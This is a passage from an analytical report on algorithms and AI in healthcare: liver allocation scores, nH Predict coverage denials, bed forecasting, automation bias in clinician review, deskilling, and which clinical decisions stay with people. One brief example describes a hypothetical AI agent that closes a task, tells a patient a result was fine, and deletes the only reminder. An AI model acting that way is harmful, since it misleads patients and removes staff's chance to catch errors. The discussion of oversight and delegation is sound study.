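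Scores modeled on patients at Scotland's transplant unit follow the same pattern. By the usual British measure, patients aged 25 to 49 had liver disease as severe as that of patients aged 60 or over. Over a five-year period (1,826 days), the software predicted that a typical older patient would live 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For a typical younger patient, it predicted 861 and 1,573 days. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same, so nearly all of the older patients' advantage came from their shorter predicted survival without one. If the software overestimates how long younger patients can wait, it will rank them too low.

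The age difference could also be partly real, because a 65-year-old may die sooner than a 30-year-old with equally abnormal blood tests. After the scheme began in 2018, death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups, which suggests that older patients had been at a disadvantage.

Younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average for a liver transplant than patients over 60, according to a BBC report that the blog Super Punch (2024) quotes. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make difficult decisions and that the matching system is saving lives. AI as Normal Technology's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* agrees that follow-up studies found the system saved more lives than the one it replaced.

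More recent official figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list. Since then, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted some of those years, so a simple comparison can't show how many lives the scheme saves.

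Complaints about the score concerned liver cancer as well as age. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* reports that patients with liver cancer rarely got livers through the score in its first three years. Compared with patients who had only chronic liver disease, they were 58% more likely to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

The review also reports that when the organization updated its kidney and pancreas schemes in September 2019, "an unexpected and untested change" affected how many liver patients appeared on the list of named offers. The change took eight days to remove. An update to one allocation system can affect patients waiting for a different organ, so a hospital or agency needs to test all the connected systems.

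A committee has since reviewed the liver scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) responds to its draft report on behalf of people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors typically diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. According to the charity, the draft recommended that:

- age should not enter the new score as an unadjusted variable
- the measure of need should include quality of life
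- patients should be able to appeal their priority
- patients and doctors should have a tool for calculating scores

The charity also complained that changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work to implement it would follow. The rules in force since October 2025 still use the Transplant Benefit Score, with age as an input.

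Some patients whom the score ranks low can still get a liver another way. When a donor dies because their heart has stopped, the liver goes to a transplant center, and its doctors choose the recipient. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of these patients and wants to keep it until a new system has proved fair. But these livers are about twice as likely to fail, so patients who depend on them take on extra risk.

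An allocation rule can also disadvantage a group even if it makes no predictions. British children waiting for a heart ranked behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children had been waiting five times longer than adults. On December 2, 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would give children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week.

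### nH Predict and the length of care

After leaving the hospital, older patients often need weeks in a nursing or rehabilitation facility. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance plans that provide federal health benefits to older Americans, decide how much of this care to cover. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed an algorithm, nH Predict, that estimates how long a patient will need such care.

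Patients and families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the estimates to override doctors and end coverage too early. A spokesperson for Optum, which is part of UnitedHealth, denied this in a statement quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, saying that the tool only guides discussions about what care a patient may need. Optum says coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of each plan.

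InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a report by the health news site STAT that internal documents set a target for staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of their predicted length. For a predicted stay of 17 days, that is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff would have had almost no room to respond to a slow recovery. If it applied to an average across patients, long stays could balance short ones, but staff would still have been under pressure to end some stays early.

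A predicted length of stay makes a poor limit, even when the prediction is accurate on average. Suppose that half of 100 similar patients need 12 days and half need 22. A prediction of 17 days matches the average, but using it as a limit would end 50 patients' stays five days early. The records would then make the tool look more accurate than it was, because no patient would stay longer than predicted.

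The complaint also alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a judge reversed. But the plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those patients may have had unusually strong cases. The figure is a reason to look closely at the other denials, but it doesn't measure how many of them were wrong.

No court has decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict as the plaintiffs allege. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let two claims proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to deal in good faith, without ruling on the facts behind them. InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that these claims concern how the insurer told members it would make decisions.

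Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that an order of March 9, 2026 has since granted the plaintiffs' requests for evidence wholly or partly in six of seven categories. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, gave them until September 14 to disclose experts who would support a class action. According to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, UnitedHealth was trying to add a new defense, and the motions on whether the case can proceed as a class action were still to come.

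The internal records could help settle the factual dispute. Investigators would need to see how often staff approved stays longer than predicted, whether managers penalized them for it, and how patients fared after their coverage ended.

### Forecasting how many beds a hospital will need

Software can help hospitals manage scarcity without ranking patients. Zella King and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2022) described a system at a London teaching hospital that forecasts how many emergency patients will need a bed in the next few hours. It uses live records to estimate each current patient's chance of admission, combines these estimates and adds a forecast for patients who have not yet arrived.

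Suppose three patients in the emergency department have admission chances of 90%, 50% and 10%. The expected number of admissions is 1.5, but a bed manager also needs to know how likely a shortage is. If the outcomes are independent, one free bed will be enough 50% of the time, and two 95.5% of the time. The manager can then decide whether keeping a second bed free is worth delaying someone else's planned operation.

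The researchers developed the system on 109,465 emergency visits. Its forecasts were off by an average of 4.0 admissions (17%), compared with 6.5 (32%) for a simpler benchmark. When they rebuilt it with data from the COVID-19 pandemic, it lost most of that advantage, with an average error of 4.2 admissions compared with 4.9 for the benchmark. Hospitals should therefore keep checking the forecasts against a simple method and expect less from them when conditions change.

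Doctors, not the forecast, decide whom to admit and who is well enough to go home, and managers decide whether to open more beds or postpone operations. A wrong forecast can still hurt patients. If it is too low, people may be left waiting on trolleys, and if it is too high, managers may cancel operations unnecessarily. The study measured the accuracy of the forecasts but did not test whether patients waited less. A hospital could test this by giving managers the forecast on randomly chosen days and comparing waiting times and canceled operations with those on other days.

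## What human review catches and misses

Most of the systems described so far leave the last step to a person. A triage officer confirms the ranking, a nurse decides whether to act on a sepsis alert, and a bed manager decides whether to postpone an operation. The usual argument for this arrangement is that a clinician will catch the software's mistakes. In experiments, clinicians catch some of them but miss many, and they sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong one.

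### When review lowers total error and when it raises it

Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong. Let c be the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w.

Review lowers the total only if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × w. Here are four invented cases, each with 1,000 outputs:

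| Machine errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 3% | 40 missed + 27 new = 67 |
| 100 | 20% | 3% | 80 missed + 27 new = 107 |
| 20 | 60% | 3% | 8 missed + 29 new = 37 |
| 20 | 60% | 1% | 8 missed + 10 new = 18 |

The reviewer in the first row reduces the machine's errors by a third. In the third row, where the machine is better, the same reviewer nearly doubles the errors, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to change wrongly. Review reduces errors only when the machine's error rate is above w ÷ (c + w), which is 4.8% for this reviewer.

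This treats all errors as equally harmful, which they aren't. In the third row, review removes 12 machine errors and adds 29 human ones. Review is still worthwhile if the errors it removes are, on average, more than about two and a half times as harmful as the ones it adds. For example, a reviewer who stops a tenfold overdose is worth having even if they sometimes order an unnecessary blood test.

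*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to do this calculation with real doctors. In the study, 46 doctors answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, 736 answers in all. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own answer.

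The doctors were wrong 215 times alone and 128 times with the model's help. But the published counts imply that the model by itself was wrong in only 92 of 736 cases, or 12.5%. With its help, the doctors ended up right in 31 of the 92 cases it got wrong (c = 34%) and wrong in 67 of the 644 cases it got right (w = 10%). At those rates, this kind of review would reduce the model's errors only if the model were wrong more than about 24% of the time.

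Whether having a clinician in the loop made things safer depends on the comparison. In Chanda and colleagues' figures, doctors who saw the model's advice made 40% fewer errors than doctors without it, but 39% more than the model alone. According to epocrates, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone may soon provide better care at five basic cognitive tasks than a combination controlled by a doctor. Chanda and colleagues' figures fit that argument, but they come from exam questions that the software had found enough evidence to answer. A doctor at the bedside can examine the patient and may know things the software doesn't, which should help the doctor catch more of its errors.

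### Accepting wrong advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested automation bias in a 2023 experiment in *JAMA*. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states written cases with chest X-rays and asked them to judge why each patient had acute respiratory failure. Participants diagnosed two cases alone and then six with a model's predictions. The researchers had made the predictions systematically biased in three of those six. Some participants also saw images meant to show what the model had relied on.

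| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of 73.0%. Explanations recovered about 2 points of the loss, which could easily be due to chance. Jabbour told the University of Michigan, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself".

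Without explanations, the gains and losses in the table would cancel out if about one prediction in five were biased. A model that is biased less often could still raise the hospital's average accuracy, but if the biased predictions all concern one group, such as older patients, that group gets worse diagnoses.

Other experiments found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a pretend AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience helped, but the drop was still large.

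Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Half of them got ChatGPT-4o's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for doctors who got the advice unaltered, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those three may have been nearer 28 points. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

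Citations, like explanations, are meant to help people check a model's answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, they helped when the model was right. Doctors who had started with a wrong answer switched to the model's correct one 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When the model was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and the cases with convincing sources may also have been the hardest. Still, a source about the right disease can seem to support the model's answer even when it contains no evidence for it.

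However, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, found some evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. But this result is little evidence of what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

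### Rejecting right advice

In Chanda and colleagues' study, automation bias was less common than the opposite error, although it gets most of the attention. Doctors switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one 17 times, and kept a wrong answer 61 times when the model had offered the right one.

The same problem may explain the result of an earlier trial. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The investigators suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but didn't test either explanation.

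*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since expanded) describes a later trial in which 101 doctors wrote management plans for cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the doctors still scored below leading models working alone. The transcripts showed that the doctors often left out good suggestions the model had made. If they had added every suggestion it gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's responses to them.

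Some of those omissions were probably not rejections. Doctors who used the model exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average, and an action counted as missing if the plan only implied it. A busy doctor may leave out routine follow-up advice without disagreeing with it.

### Inattention and alert fatigue

Software can also mislead a reviewer by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A ward nurse could similarly miss sepsis in a patient whom the software hasn't flagged.

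Long periods of good performance probably make this worse, but these experiments can't show by how much because they were short and the suggestions were often wrong (12 out of 40 in the mammography experiment, and in three of six cases in the Pakistani trial). A nurse might go months without seeing a reliable ventilator make a serious mistake, while participants in an experiment may become suspicious sooner. But participants may also be less careful, because they have no real patient to worry about.

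Alert fatigue occurs when staff receive so many alerts that they stop giving each one proper attention. The evidence for it is weaker than for automation bias. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) mentions that false markings on the screen can exhaust doctors and that some found the alert sound especially disturbing, but it doesn't measure the effect on detection.

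Hospitals can easily count how often staff override alerts, but a high rate doesn't prove fatigue. Epic's first sepsis model was wrong in seven of eight flagged stays at Michigan, so staff there would have been right to dismiss most of its alerts. The number of correct alerts that staff dismiss is what matters, and the override rate doesn't measure it. In the ward from the first section, software raises 116 flags and 18 are correct. One nurse dismisses all 98 false flags and 6 of the true ones. Another dismisses 90% of flags without looking, which on average means 88 false ones and 16 true ones. Both override 104 flags, but the first responds to 12 patients with the infection and the second to 2.

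### Whether doctors lose skill

Some doctors now use software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether these doctors get worse when the software is off. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers, where the software was on some days and off on others. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

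In the three months before doctors started using the software, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

The patients may have differed in other ways, however. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, partway through the study. This freed capacity, so the centers took more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers such differences a major concern. She also notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find.

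The results with the software on are another reason for doubt. Doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. If skill loss was the whole explanation, the software, which is meant to raise detection, failed to make up for it. It is at least as plausible that the patients who came that winter had fewer adenomas to find. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, which matter more for cancer, per examination before and after.

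Between 2021 and 2025, Pedersen and colleagues ran a longer study in Norway, with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without software, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

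Less experienced doctors improved while they had the software, but experienced doctors did not. Neither group did significantly worse after it was gone, though the study was too small to rule out a modest decline.

The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors still used the software on other days, so they may have paid less attention on days without it, and their attention might recover if the software were removed for good. Pedersen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Unfortunately, the Polish situation is closer to a hospital outage, when staff who normally rely on software suddenly have to work without it. Neither study shows what happens to the skills of intensive care staff who seldom adjust a ventilator.

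### Ways to improve review

One common proposal is that clinicians should commit to a judgment before they see the software's advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested this on 70 doctors with a version of GPT-4 that compared their reasoning with its own and listed the disagreements. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion and 85% when they saw its opinion first. The overall difference between the last two scores was not significant, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

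This is evidence against a large general benefit from judging first. It doesn't show whether judging first helps doctors resist bad advice, since the investigators planted no errors. The AI's second opinion was also flawed, because the AI could see the doctor's answer when the doctor had gone first. Its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to keep the doctor and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both have finished.

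Showing uncertainty could help staff decide which outputs to check most carefully, and software can use it to send only doubtful cases to people. If the better machine from the earlier example makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and marks 100 outputs as doubtful, including 15 of the errors, the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and overturns 3% of correct outputs now fixes 9 errors and adds about 3. That leaves 14 errors, compared with 37 when the reviewer checked everything. But if the doubtful group contains only 2 of the 20 errors, no better than a random sample, review leaves about 22, slightly worse than no review. The method works only if the machine marks its wrong outputs as doubtful, and a systematically biased model may assign them high confidence.

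The strongest evidence for this approach comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women. AI software assigned each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and also helped them read it. According to Sánchez, this arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and it cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much the sorting contributed. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

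Sending fewer cases to people also gives them more time for each. In an eight-hour shift, a reviewer has 29 seconds for each of 1,000 outputs, or almost five minutes for each of 100. It is less clear whether protected time improves review, and neither of the following trials varied time alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, so some of the gain may have come from thinking for longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who followed the instructions and answered first spent about a minute and a half longer per case than those who saw the AI's opinion first, but didn't score any better.

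The evidence for sending fewer alerts comes mostly from comparisons between hospitals. Staff evaluated most of the sepsis alerts from TREWS, which suggests that people keep responding when alerts are right often enough, but clinicians had also helped design that system. A hospital could test whether fewer alerts help by randomly assigning wards to a stricter alert threshold, then counting both the infections that staff treated late and the alerts they ignored.

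The Polish doctors worked without the software in almost half of their examinations after it arrived, yet their detection rate still fell. If the decline was real, regular practice without the system was not enough to prevent skill loss. Sánchez proposes auditing how well clinicians perform unaided, which would at least show a hospital whether their skills are declining.

The second reviewer can also be a language model. Wu and colleagues had language models check each other's management plans and found that teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company checking their own work. The result depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and some combinations made the plans worse. As with human review, a second model helps only if it catches more errors than it introduces.

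A hospital can measure this for its own reviewers, human or not, by giving them past cases for which it has established the right answer. Some should contain software errors and most should not, because a test made up entirely of errors would measure c but not w.

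## Which decisions should stay with people

A hospital can't rely on error rates alone to choose which decisions to give its human reviewers. Someone who takes a ventilator from one patient to give it to another owes the first patient's family an explanation, however accurate the score behind the decision. Ethicists and doctors have proposed several tests for dividing decisions between people and machines. Most support letting a machine make small oxygen changes and having people decide whether to take a ventilator away. The tests conflict on who should decide to start treatment for sepsis.

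### Five tests

Some decisions can't wait for a person, but researchers disagree about whether AI should make them alone. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, see an "urgent need" for AI that acts without oversight where decisions take seconds and a human check would cause unacceptable delay. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, sort clinical tasks into four tiers, and time-critical consequences are one reason to put a task in the tier that generative AI may never carry out alone. Both groups have a point, because a short deadline makes it risky to wait for a person but also leaves nobody time to catch the AI's mistakes.

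Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, distinguish between undoing an action and getting the patient's care back on course. In their example, a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin is traveling when a blood test is due. An AI agent reschedules the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine and closes the task. Staff could undo any of these steps, but if closing the task deletes the only reminder, the missed test may go unnoticed.

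Liu and Liu use the term "recovery margin" for the remaining chance to put things right. It depends on the patient's body, whether staff can arrive in time, and whether they have the information to see that something is wrong. Even small, reversible oxygen changes can use it up, as in the earlier example where oxygen had reached its maximum before the alarm sounded.

Another test is whether the software can measure what it is supposed to achieve. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen saturation fairly well, apart from the errors already described. No single reading identifies sepsis, and the number of cases depends on the definition. Nobody can measure how much a patient will benefit from a ventilator, because that would require comparing the same patient's survival with and without one.

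In *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026) classify software partly by whether it deals with one patient or several. One of their examples is software that ranks all the patients in a unit by risk of deterioration so that staff can plan their rounds. An error in one patient's score can delay care for another, and nothing in the second patient's record would show why.

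The last test is whether the patient can contest the result. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* says that an AI output supports a shared decision only if the patient can identify what part the output played, clinicians can check and dispute it, and the plan can still change. For a patient in intensive care, the appeal must also happen before the decision causes harm.

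### An oxygen change, sepsis treatment and a reallocated ventilator

| Test | Small oxygen change | Starting sepsis treatment | Moving a ventilator to another patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Hours, if staff score patients in advance |
| Can staff reverse it? | Yes, if they notice in time | Partly: they can stop a drug but not undo an allergic reaction | Often not |
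| Can software measure the goal? | Mostly | Poorly | No, it can only predict survival |
| Does it trade one patient against another? | No | Only indirectly, through staff time | Yes |
| Can the patient contest it? | Rarely, but staff can override it | Often, if awake | Usually only through someone else |

A sedated patient can't object to an oxygen change, so that decision fails the last test. This hardly matters for a single small change that a nurse can cancel in seconds, but it matters more for the oxygen target, which determines thousands of such changes.

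The need for speed is a reason to let software start sepsis treatment, while poor measurement is a reason to have a person check first. A rough calculation shows how closely balanced these reasons can be. Suppose that 20% of patients with sepsis die and that a nurse takes 15 minutes to check an alert. If each hour of delay raises deaths by 4%, the check raises them by about 1%, or one extra death for every 500 true cases. If the software raises three false alerts for each true one, it would also flag 1,500 people without sepsis for every 500 with it, and the nurse could spare them unnecessary treatment. Counting only deaths, the check is worthwhile if that treatment would kill more than one in 1,500 of them. If the check takes an hour, the threshold is one in 375.

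This favors the nurse, who would in practice dismiss some true cases and approve some false ones. It also ignores harms other than death, and the delay may not account for all of the 4%. Still, the argument for human approval depends on how quickly someone responds. A hospital can avoid some of the conflict by splitting the decision. Software could alert a pharmacist to prepare the antibiotics, as in the MetroHealth trial, while a clinician examines the patient and decides whether to give them.

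Pan and colleagues resolve conflicts differently, by moving a task to a more restrictive tier when the patient is unstable, the data are unreliable or an error would be hard to reverse. This is sensible for a chatbot that drafts treatment plans, because a plan can usually wait for a doctor to read it. It would be a poor rule for a ventilator, because an unstable patient is the one who most needs oxygen within 30 seconds.

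### Setting a rule, applying it and reviewing the result

A decision may need people at some stages and not at others. With automatic oxygen control, a doctor sets the target, the ventilator adjusts the oxygen to meet it, and a nurse reviews the trend. Under the University of California's plan for scarce ventilators, a working group wrote the rule, a triage officer applies it, and a separate committee reviews some of the results.

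Supporters of delegation mostly want machines to apply rules that people have set. *What Can COVID-19 Teach Us about Using AI in Pandemics?* argues that AI would apply criteria consistently under human supervision and could help people debate the ethics before a disaster. *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* sets out a step-by-step procedure for rationing ventilators. It starts with patients who have the best chance of surviving and need the shortest treatment, and considers life expectancy only if the shortage is so severe that these criteria aren't enough. The paper describes this as a guide for fast decisions with limited information, which is different from working out the best result in each case.

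A rule written in advance can be wrong in ways its writers could not foresee. In the simulation described earlier, New York's ventilator guidelines led to more deaths, and a machine would have followed them more closely than a doctor who doubted them. Whoever reviews the results therefore needs the power to suspend the rule, as well as to check that the points were added correctly.

Liu and Liu propose that a person review the software's permission to act when the situation has changed enough that the permission may no longer be valid. They call these points reauthorization boundaries, and crossing one automatically narrows what the software may do until the person has reviewed it. For an oxygen controller, the boundary might be 60% oxygen. The controller should still be able to raise the oxygen beyond that while it waits for the doctor, but perhaps not lower it again. Liu and Liu have not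 tested the idea on patients, and they say each use would need its own thresholds.

Some disputes are about the rule itself, and changing who applies it would not help. In *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation*, Reynolds, Guidry-Grimes and Savin (2020) argue that taking a disabled person's own ventilator is an assault on their bodily and social integrity. On that view, neither a triage officer nor an AI system should ever be allowed to take it.

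### Who answers for the decision

The most common argument for leaving decisions to people is that a machine can't be responsible for them. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, traces the debate to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that nobody has enough control over a machine that changes its own rules to be responsible for what it does. Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons. If they are right, an AI system could seriously harm a patient and no one would be responsible.

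Daniel Tigard and Ezio Di Nucci reply that there is no such gap. A doctor who relies on software chose to do so, and doctors often can't fully explain their own judgments either, yet people still hold them responsible.

Giubilini thinks the dispute depends on what responsibility means. A truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own doesn't deserve blame, but he still owes the family an explanation, because drivers have a duty not to hit people. In the same way, a doctor who relied on a tool more accurate than any colleague may have to answer for a missed cancer without deserving blame. Benjamin Lang and colleagues object that this assumes, without showing, that relying on an opaque tool fulfills the doctor's duty of care. They want developers, hospitals and clinicians to accept responsibility together.

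*Care ethics and the transformation of care* warns that when a whole network shares responsibility, a particular patient's needs can become nobody's concern. It also borrows the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human gets blamed when a system fails. In *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, one nurse asked who would be responsible if a nurse strictly followed an AI system's triage advice and the patient was treated too late.

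These arguments support having someone answerable for each decision, but they don't show that a person has to make each decision. Giubilini limits his analysis to cases where a human has the final say, which excludes a ventilator that changes the oxygen every 30 seconds. The doctor who chose the oxygen target and the hospital that chose the device can still answer for those changes.

*Accountability for large language models in health care* proposes a practical standard called earned delegation. Before a language model influences care, the evidence for it should be as strong as the stakes require and come from the setting where staff will use it. Clinicians need enough time and authority to overrule the model, so by this standard a nurse who has 29 seconds to approve each output is not providing oversight. The vendor, hospital and clinical service should also agree beforehand who is responsible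 for foreseeable failures.

Medical organizations favor human authority, but their wording differs. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025) accepts that AI may work independently on specific, well-defined tasks, "but always under human accountability". The World Health Professions Alliance, which represents dentists, nurses, pharmacists, doctors and physiotherapists, says in its *EB158 Individual Statement* that licensed professionals must "retain final clinical authority". In *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (Physicians Practice, 2026), the chief executive of the American Medical Association says that AI "cannot replace physician judgment".

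The WMA's position clearly allows automatic oxygen control. The alliance's position may too, if setting the target counts as final authority. All three bodies speak for professions whose authority is at stake, which is a reason to examine the argument behind each statement, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### Discretion, consistency and bias

People can notice facts that a rule left out, while a program with no field for those facts will not use them. For example, a triage officer might learn that a patient's kidney readings have been high for years, or that the only person who can speak for the patient is on the way to the hospital.

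Discretion also allows fatigue and prejudice to affect decisions. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) gives more detail on the large audit of American emergency visits mentioned earlier. Staff more often rated patients as too urgent than not urgent enough, but they under-triaged about 176,000 visits. Besides the racial gap already described, they were 37% more likely to under-triage patients who had recently been in intensive care, even though those stays were in the records. A program that reads every record could probably reduce this error.

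The reply is that software can be consistently biased, as the care management score was. Basu similarly worries most that software will sort people by their social identity or how they describe their symptoms. He accepts that any system with limited capacity has to sort people, but he thinks sorting is legitimate only if it follows medical need.

A hospital can test software for bias by running it on thousands of past patients, which it can't do with a triage nurse. This is an advantage only if the hospital runs the tests. Ventilator rationing also fails Basu's standard whether people or software do it, because crisis plans favor patients who are likely to survive over those in greatest need.

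### Consent, reasons and relief for staff

Pan and colleagues argue that the patient should have final authority over decisions that depend on personal values. For important recommendations, they want doctors to tell patients that AI supported the analysis, that a doctor reviewed it and that uncertainty remains. Doctors would also tell patients that they can ask questions or, where the law allows, decline the AI's involvement. This would be easy before planned surgery, but not before every ventilator adjustment. Consent to those adjustments has to cover the whole course of treatment, as consent to an anesthetic does.

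Consent is less useful in rationing, because few patients would agree to give up a ventilator they need. *Prioritising ‘already-scarce’ intensive care unit resources in the midst of COVID-19*, a South African paper, recommends telling patients and families at admission that intensive care is a trial for a limited time, which at least lets the family know the rule before it applies to them. It also recommends full palliative care for the patient and emotional support for the family if staff later withdraw the ventilator.

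Patients who can't consent may still deserve reasons for decisions about their care. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* summarizes an argument by Alan Rubel and colleagues that algorithms may give no rationale for a decision, leave no room for appeal and let the people who deploy them avoid the consequences. This objection is strong against an opaque model but weaker against a points system. "Your father's score rose from 2 to 5 because his kidneys and circulation failed" is clearer than many explanations based on clinical judgment. A family may also want to hear the explanation from someone who can answer questions and who had the power to decide otherwise. A program can write the explanation, but it can't have had that power.

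One argument for delegating these decisions is that making them strains staff. In *Ethics Education in COVID-19*, one group of medical students wanted automatic risk scores and a committee to choose who gets a ventilator, so that the doctor at the bedside would not feel guilty. Two other groups opposed ever taking a ventilator away from a patient.

Sparing doctors the distress of triage decisions doesn't require a machine to make them. Of the 26 state guidelines that Piscitello and colleagues reviewed, 22 discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another, and 15 recommended triage committees, partly to reduce distress among treating doctors. The other 11 didn't say who should decide. Speed is also a weaker reason to let a machine decide here than it is for oxygen, since a committee can rank patients before the last ventilator is in use.

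### In the Moment: software matched to a medic's values

If experts disagree about whom to treat first, software could copy the priorities of a particular expert. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2022), which funds research for the US military, set up the In the Moment program to test this with battlefield triage. Its manager writes in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) that the program defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. According to Smith and colleagues, the program aims to develop software that can take over such decisions with no human in the loop.

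Researchers measure medics' priorities by asking them to make choices that have no agreed answer. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, lists four such priorities: how much medics favor patients who were not to blame for the situation, how much they favor their own unit, how much they protect themselves, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have.

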